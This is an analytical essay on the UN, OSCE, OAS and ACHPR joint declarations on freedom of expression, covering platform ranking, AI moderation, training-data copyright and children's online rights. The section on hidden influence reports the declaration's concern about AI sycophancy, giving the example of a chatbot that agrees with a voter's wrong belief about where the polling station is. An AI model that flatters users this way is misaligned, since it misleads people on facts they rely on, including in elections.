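Paragraph 2a ii of the 2020 declaration contains the clearest rule on ranking in either text. Platforms should make a "reasonable effort" to give users access to a diversity of political views and ensure that automated tools, such as ranking, do not "unduly hinder access" to election content or to diverse viewpoints, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". The main duties in the 2017 declaration applied to companies that *intend* to restrict content, which left out most ranking decisions. The 2020 rule covers those decisions because it also applies to unintentional effects.

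The word "unduly" is hard to apply because a feed has a limited number of places near the top, so every ranking hinders somebody. Judging that a party's posts rank too low requires a standard for where they should rank, and the mandate holders did not supply one. Equal exposure would give a party with fifty members as much space as the governing party, while exposure in proportion to past votes would give an advantage to whoever won the last election.

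An analysis of the 2025 German election, cited in Khan's report, shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. It found that 78 per cent of the political content recommended by TikTok, and 64 per cent of that recommended by X, supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, which was polling below 25 per cent. The recommendations were badly skewed relative to the polls, but might look less so relative to how much each party posted or how eagerly people watched. Either way, the figures describe what the platforms recommended, which can be counted without access to training data.

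Paragraph 2a v of the 2020 declaration says companies should be open about their use of automated tools and "any practical impact" of those tools, though "not necessarily the specific coding". It covers the results an AI system produces, whereas the 2019 declaration dealt mainly with what goes into one. Figures on results reveal few trade secrets and need not expose anyone's personal data. They are also more useful to voters, who care more about whether a filter deletes accurate posts than about the examples used to train it.

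Figures on outcomes can mislead, however, especially if the company compiles them. Suppose a platform deletes 10,000 posts as false election information, 1,000 users appeal, and it restores 400 of the posts. If it reports only the deletions and restorations, its error rate appears to be 4 per cent. But it was wrong in 40 per cent of the cases it reviewed, and nobody has checked the other 9,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent. An outside reviewer could narrow the range by checking a few hundred deletions at random, but would need access to the deleted posts. Impact figures are still the better starting point, but they need the access that 3d calls for to be believable.

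### The journalist and the small party

Paragraph 2a ii helps the journalist somewhat. It covers automated tools "such as" ranking, so it should also cover a filter that deletes an accurate post about polling stations. The platform cannot excuse itself by saying that it meant no harm. But neither the 2019 nor the 2020 text adds a right to notice or a deadline for an appeal, so the journalist still depends on the 2017 rules. An audit under 3d might find the bad labels, but most likely only in time for the next election. A state that followed 1c ii would have no case against the journalist, because the post was accurate.

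The 2020 declaration was the first to really improve the small party's position. The party can now argue that the platform's software unduly hinders access to its views, even though nobody intended that, but it still has to show that the effect is undue. If the platform answers that few people want to read the party's posts, the party could fairly reply that few have had the chance. Hiding posts that are predicted to attract little interest tends to make the prediction come true. Under 2a v the platform should at least disclose the effect of its ranking. Even if the figures support the party, the declaration provides no body to hear its complaint.

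### Uses by the UN, the OAS and Meta's Oversight Board

None of the 118 footnotes in Khan's 2025 report cites a joint declaration, although its title is almost the same as that of the 2020 declaration, which her predecessor helped to adopt. The nearest is a link to a joint statement on AI from May 2025. Her recommendations overlap with 2a ii and 2a v of the 2020 declaration, since she asks platforms to explain their algorithms and to make sure that recommender systems do not "disproportionately amplify" extreme views. The 2020 rule is about hiding content rather than promoting it, but moving some posts up a ranked feed pushes others down. The overlap could come from the declaration or from years of public argument about the same platforms.

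The evidence from the OAS is weaker. Parmar lists the OAS rapporteur's annual reports of February 2020 and March 2021 as mentioning or reproducing joint declarations, but does not say which declarations or paragraphs. Like Kaye's tweets about the 2017 text, these reports do not show that the declarations influenced anyone outside the mandates. Parmar also notes that an association of independent electronic media put the 2019 text on its website.

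In 2022 Parmar predicted that the Oversight Board might start to use the declarations. The Board later listed the 2022 declaration on gender justice among the standards that "informed" its analysis in a decision about a post on a Syrian activist. This was only a mention, with no paragraph cited, and it did not concern the 2019 or 2020 declaration.

The Oversight Board's election decisions would have given it better opportunities to cite the joint declarations. In the Australian case, one user had posted an electoral commission screenshot with the words "vote early, vote often, and vote NO". The Board upheld the removal of that post and a similar one to protect the right to vote, and recommended that Meta publish its definition of "illegal voting". It relied on the Covenant, general comments by the Human Rights Committee and two reports by the UN rapporteur. It used the same kinds of sources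 in the Biden case. *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024), in which the Board draws lessons from its election cases, does not cite a joint declaration either.

The declarations may have reached the Board indirectly, through the rapporteur's work. Three of the four UN reports that the Board listed in the Biden case appear on Parmar's list of reports that refer to joint declarations. However, a footnote in a report does not show that a declaration was a reason for the Board's decision.

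The Board has independently reached similar conclusions on ranking. After the disputed election in Venezuela, it criticised Meta for making political content less visible and recommended that such content get the same reach as other content during crises, according to Digital Watch's *Meta’s oversight board rules on content moderation in Venezuela amidst post-election crisis*. This standard gives "unduly" a definite meaning, though it would not help a small party against a large one. In its 2024 paper, the Board also said users should be able to appeal when Meta demotes a post because of a fact-checker's rating, a right the 2020 declaration does not include.

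### The ranking sentence in 2026

The clearest reuse of the 2020 text is in the 2026 declaration on children. Under the 2020 declaration, platforms were to make a reasonable effort to let "users" find "a diversity of political views and perspectives". The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR mandate holders asked companies in 2026 to do the same for "children", but dropped the word "political". Both declarations also say that automated tools, such as ranking, should not "whether intentionally or unintentionally, unduly hinder access" to diverse viewpoints, though the 2026 version omits the 2020 reference to election content.

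The mandate holders did not say they were reusing their own wording, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. The sentence was first a rule for elections, when a few weeks of poor ranking could affect a result, and it now applies all year to anyone under 18. The 2026 version also asks platforms to explain how their recommender systems work and to offer users choices, such as switching off recommendations based on profiling. Users could then turn the system off without having to prove that it unduly hinders anything.

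## The 2025 declaration on AI and the 2026 declaration on children

Between 2021 and 2024 the mandate holders wrote about politicians' speech, gender justice, media freedom in democracies and the climate crisis. The OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media lists these four declarations, and none of their titles mentions algorithms or AI. The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR mandate holders adopted on 24 October 2025, made software the main subject again. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, as well as the older software that deletes and ranks content.

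### How the 2025 text came about

The four mandate holders met in Brussels for World Press Freedom Day and, on 7 May 2025, promised guidance on AI in OSCE's *Joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025). Each also made a personal statement. Jan Braathu of the OSCE objected to AI companies using journalism without permission, credit or payment. Pedro Vaca of the OAS wanted developers to consider freedom of expression from the earliest stages. Geereesha Topsy Sonoo, the African rapporteur, said that AI built elsewhere works poorly in African languages. All three points are in the declaration, so the mandate holders had settled part of their position before they consulted the public.

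The consultation closed on 28 July. *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025), the submission from the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, describes an online questionnaire with eleven questions and a 500-word limit. OSCE's *Conference Report* describes a preview of the finished text at a reception in Vienna on 22 October. The formal launch came two days later at the congress of the International Press Institute (IPI), a network of journalists. Vaca, Braathu and Topsy Sonoo spoke, and IPI's *Launch of the Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression* lists Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19 as the moderator.

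The preamble credits neither ARTICLE 19 nor the Centre for Law and Democracy. Both were still credited in 2022, so the credit disappeared between the 2023 declaration and this one. Bukovská's role at the launch shows that ARTICLE 19 was still involved in some way, but not that it drafted any of the text. An open consultation partly addresses Parmar's complaint that two organisations had a monopoly on the drafting, though the declaration still does not name its drafters.

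Some of the submissions closely resemble the final text. One is *Public Consultation on Freedom of Expression and Artificial Intelligence* (Garay, González Mama and colleagues, 2025), from CELE, a free-expression research centre in Buenos Aires. CELE asked for fast appeals, human review of posts that depend on context, and public impact assessments, and the final text contains a version of all three. To show how filters can miss context, CELE cited police officers in the United States who play loud copyrighted music on patrol so that platforms will take down videos of them.

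Derechos Digitales got less of what it wanted. It asked developers to disclose which public and private data they had trained on, and governments to suspend or ban AI systems that fail basic human rights criteria. The mandate holders settled for "access to data, appropriate to the context", which is weaker than the full disclosure they had demanded in 2019. They said states should not permit uses of AI that "can clearly undermine" freedom of expression, but they proposed no moratorium. They also said companies should work with civil society on industry standards that include red lines, which means companies would help set their own limits.

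### Hidden influence and the right to form opinions

The mandate holders acknowledge that AI can help people speak and find information, for instance through translation and speech-to-text. Garay and colleagues give the example of Operación Retuit, a Venezuelan YouTube channel on which two AI-generated presenters read the news so that the journalists behind it can stay anonymous.

Most of the harms in the declaration come from influence that users do not notice. Recommender systems have a "gatekeeper role" because they determine which news people come across, and AI models may favour whatever holds attention over what is accurate. Generative AI can also show what the mandate holders call "sycophancy", mirroring a user's beliefs and producing persuasive or pleasing answers. For example, a chatbot might agree with a voter who wrongly says the polling station is still at the school, instead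 of giving the new address.

According to the declaration, sycophancy undermines "the right to accurate and pluralistic information", but Article 19 of the Covenant contains no right to accurate information. People can fairly demand accuracy from an election authority, but the state would have to enforce a general right to accuracy against everyone else, and that would bring back the false-news laws that the 2017 declaration told states to abolish.

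The mandate holders' boldest claim is that AI intrudes on the absolute right to form opinions free from "non-consensual interference and manipulation" when it "undermines human autonomy or creativity". The Covenant permits no exceptions to that right, so the definition of an intrusion has to be narrow.

This one is too broad. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may become less creative, but nobody has manipulated the student's opinions. A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to steer undecided voters towards one candidate is a much better example of manipulation. Concealment would be a sensible dividing line, since freedom of expression exists to protect open persuasion. It is debatable whether current law reaches that far. Experts at the OSCE's Vienna conference concluded, two days before the launch, that existing protection for freedom of thought was inadequate.

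### What the 2025 text would change for the journalist and the party

The recommendations have separate headings for states, companies, investors, journalists and others. This avoids the problem with the 2019 declaration, which called for remedies without specifying who should provide them. States should pass laws requiring human rights due diligence, open to "external, independent and transparent scrutiny", at every stage of an AI system's life. Companies should publish their assessments. If an assessment finds harm to freedom of expression, the law should require the company to reduce the harm and help remedy it.

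Under such a law, the platform in the invented example would have had to study its election filter before switching it on. A test on a few hundred accurate posts about moved polling stations would probably have exposed the error. Without outside scrutiny, a company can choose an easy test. Garay and colleagues criticised the European Union's AI Act for leaving much of the protection of rights to developers' own assessments. The declaration goes further, but it does not specify who appoints and pays the outsiders.

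Transparency should also cover the whole life of the system, to help people find bias, identify harm, assign liability and get a remedy. This is broader than the 2019 rule on data. An auditor could also ask about design choices, such as the score above which the platform deletes a post and the goal of its ranking software.

The journalist gains most from the new rule on appeals. Companies should offer an appeal with a "prompt and specific time limit", a deadline that was missing in 2017. For harder cases, they should offer a review with human oversight. A case can be hard because of the content, the political or cultural conditions, or the severity of the penalty. A deletion in the week before an election easily qualifies because of the political conditions. The user can still go to court.

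Two weaknesses remain. A platform could call a fourteen-day limit prompt, which would be useless to a journalist with seven days left. "Human oversight" also doesn't require a human to make the decision, since an employee who approves hundreds of automated rulings an hour is arguably overseeing them. Garay and colleagues had wanted to bar AI from making the final decision wherever ethical judgment or accountability is needed.

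The main question for the small party is whether it can appeal a low ranking. The appeals rule covers "content governance decisions", and the same sentence mentions content curation, so the party has a reasonable argument. The platform would answer that its software made no decision about the party. Even if the party won that point, the only test the reviewer could apply would be the 2020 one about unduly hindering access, which the 2025 preamble reaffirms along with all the earlier declarations.

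This list of duties now includes investors. Under the declaration, banks and funds should carry out due diligence before they finance AI, and should not fund companies that lack "adequate human rights safeguards". This could work well for a fund about to buy a tenth of a start-up, which can ask for the election filter's test results and decline to invest. It makes less sense for a pension fund that holds a small share of every large company through an index, and the declaration does not distinguish between the two kinds of investor.

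### State AI against "harmful expression"

The declaration's most troubling phrase is in its first recommendation to states, which says they should use AI to "counter the spread of disinformation and other harmful expression". The mandate holders had rejected government-imposed filters in 2017.

The two positions are compatible if "counter" means answering false statements. An election authority could use AI to spot a rumour about polling stations and publish the right addresses within the hour. Other recommendations support this reading, since they require any restriction to pass the three-part test and say officials must not use AI to spread disinformation. But "counter" could equally mean finding posts and pressing platforms to delete them. The word "harmful" would not prevent this, because plenty of lawful speech harms somebody. Garay and colleagues had warned in July that vague rules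 on "harmful content" lead to the restriction of legitimate speech.

Governments in Latin America already use AI to monitor online speech. CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026), a submission to the Inter-American rapporteur, describes a unit that Argentina's security ministry set up in 2024 to patrol social networks with AI and anticipate disturbances. In 2021, Colombia's police told the Inter-American Commission that they had done more than 21,000 hours of AI-assisted online patrolling during social protests. CELE argues that states should enforce existing laws on fraud, impersonation, electoral manipulation and incitement before inventing new categories of bad speech.

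The declaration tells states not to use digital surveillance against journalists, human rights defenders and civil society "as a tool to silence the media and discourage criticism". A ministry could reply that its purpose is public order, and an ordinary citizen who posts about a protest does not clearly belong to any of the three groups. Derechos Digitales had proposed a better rule, which would ban surveillance that uses AI to classify or suppress anyone's online expression. The mandate holders should have adopted it, or at least limited the first recommendation to what the state itself publishes.

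### Consent and payment for training data

States should have data protection and copyright rules under which companies train AI on the basis of "consent and compensation", among other things. Technology providers should not use journalists' work, for example in AI-generated summaries, without consent, attribution or compensation. If a search engine answers a voter's question with a summary of a journalist's report, the voter may never open the article, in which case the news site loses the visit and the advertising income.

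Copyright law in some places allows copying for data analysis without permission. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, for instance, lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, and lets others do so unless the owner has reserved the right. A state that took the declaration literally would have to narrow such exceptions, including those for universities, but the mandate holders don't mention them.

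In 2026 CELE objected to paid licensing in general, without naming the declaration. Licence fees raise the cost of entry, so local developers, universities and research centres drop out, leaving the market to a few large companies. The objection is awkward for the mandate holders because in the same list they ask states to reduce market concentration and to fund models for minority languages. A university team building a model for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, for example, could not afford the licences.

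Derechos Digitales argues, on the other side, that technology companies have already undermined many news outlets' business and now train commercial systems on their work without paying them. It adds that if the outlets close, there will be less journalism for any model to learn from. Garay and colleagues accept that AI summaries take revenue from the press but prefer other remedies, such as clear citations, links to the original and alternative funding for the media.

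Separate rules for training and output would address most of both concerns. A rule on AI summaries that replace news articles would protect journalists while leaving universities free to train translation models. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe with advice from Jensen (2026), notes that AI-generated content based on protected works can itself infringe copyright. The Council of Europe excluded copyright from its guidance note on generative AI and free expression. The mandate holders chose to address copyright, so they needed to address exceptions too.

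### Terms without thresholds

Much of the 2025 declaration depends on adjectives. It calls for "meaningful" transparency, "adequate" safeguards and a "healthy" information environment, and says companies should not export surveillance technology where there is a "significant risk" of abuse. It does not define any of these terms.

CELE makes this criticism most forcefully about "information integrity". The mandate holders used the phrase in Brussels and echoed it in the declaration's call for trust in the "integrity of the information order". The centre points out that the phrase is not a category in international law and that it invites governments to judge the quality or truth of what people say. In a country with weak courts, a minister could use the phrase against critics.

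According to the preamble, AI changes quickly, its effects depend on the context, and the subject needs "continuous learning and review". This partly justifies the vagueness. A numerical limit on a filter's error rate might be out of date within a year, and it is fair to leave due diligence open-ended because the harm from a vague duty to investigate is mostly wasted effort. Vague grounds for restricting speech are more dangerous, and the first step of the three-part test forbids them. The mandate holders could have kept "meaningful" and dropped "harmful".

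### The 2026 declaration on children

The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR mandate holders adopted the declaration on children on 4 May 2026, and the African Commission published it on 2 June. The heading of the Spanish version, *Declaración conjunta sobre el derecho a la libertad de expresión* (2026), has the date 1 June. Restrictions on children's expression must pass the three-part test and comply with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes a child's best interests a primary consideration.

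The mandate holders say platforms should avoid "over-reliance on automated means" in moderation, but they set no limit. The recommendation goes beyond the right to an appeal because it concerns how platforms moderate in the first place. Children may need this more than adults, since a 13-year-old is less likely to work through an appeals form.

The option to switch off profiling-based recommendations applies to "users", not only to children, so platforms can offer it without checking anyone's age. The mandate holders warn that some methods of checking age create serious privacy problems. Other design rules would make children's accounts private by default and end features that encourage addictive behaviour, such as infinite scrolling.

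Several demands in the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR text are in tension with each other. The mandate holders recommend parental supervision tools, but also recognise that many children have controlling or violent parents and need independent sources of help. They want companies to build devices specifically for children, because adapted adult devices may not be safe enough. But they also ask states to take account of children who share a device with adults, often because the family can afford only one.

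The declaration briefly warns that children who rely too much on chatbots for "advice and companionship" may develop distorted views of relationships and reality. It says companies should build AI tools that encourage critical thinking, but it sets no specific rules for companion chatbots, such as a limit on hours or a duty to refer a distressed child to a person.

The language on sexual images is much firmer. States "must prohibit" AI tools from creating and distributing sexualised images of children, and should treat these images as seriously as other child sexual abuse imagery. Safe design is necessary but not enough, so a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had a filter. Because a tool cannot be prosecuted, a legislature would still have to decide who commits the offence. The user who requests an image is the obvious defendant, and a developer who knowingly leaves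 the function available is another plausible one.

The mandate holders are cautious about blanket social media bans, which they say "may have a disproportionate impact" on children's expression, especially for those with no offline alternative. Such bans were already spreading. UN Geneva (2026) reported that Australia had barred under-16s from platforms in December 2025, that Indonesia and Malaysia had followed, and that more than a dozen other countries were considering bans. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that children can easily get round such bans and may move to less monitored spaces.

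Suppose the journalist in the invented example is 15 and runs a local news account. A ban would silence the account more completely than the election filter did, and the 2025 right of appeal would help little, because the company would only be obeying the law. The journalist would have to challenge the law itself. The word "may" would weaken that challenge, since a government could say that the mandate holders had left room for its ban.

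Critics of bans disagree about what should replace them. More than 140 organisations and experts signed 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the ‘Child safety online’ report* (2026), which supports making providers prove that their services are safe for minors and proposes prohibiting or restricting high-risk features. *EFF Submission to OHCHR Consultation on Child Rights and Safety* (Collings and Greene, 2026), from a US digital rights group, argues that removing features young people value can make their lives less safe overall, because some of them have no other refuge from a dangerous home. This is a strong argument against removing private messages or support groups, but a weak one against the rule on infinite scrolling, because a page with a "next" button gives a child the same information.

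### Mentions of the two texts

Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Joint UN, OSCE, OAS, ACHPR Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression* (2025) is a teaching-portal entry that summarises the 2025 declaration for lecturers. Media Rights Agenda's *Global Experts Issue Joint Declaration to Protect Children’s Freedom of Expression* summarises the 2026 declaration. These mentions may bring the declarations to people who later rely on them, but neither reports a court, regulator or company changing a decision because of them.

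The mandate holders' own institutions provide no stronger evidence that the 2025 declaration is being used. The preamble to the 2026 declaration reaffirms it, but each new declaration reaffirms its predecessors. The OSCE states on its page for the 2025 declaration that it does not necessarily endorse the views expressed, and a mandate holder does not speak for the member states. The Inter-American rapporteur's consultation on AI, to which CELE replied in March 2026, could lead to more substantial use, though a citation by the Inter-American Court would count for more.

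A ruling in France came closest to the 2026 declaration's position on bans. *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety* (Dittmer, Candia and Dhman, 2026) reports that the country's top court blocked a teenage social media ban over privacy and freedom of expression. The 5Rights Foundation statement cites the same decision, dated 14 August 2026, for the principle that age restrictions must be proportionate and respect children's best interests. The declaration includes those standards, but they come from treaties decades older, so the judges could have applied them without having read it.
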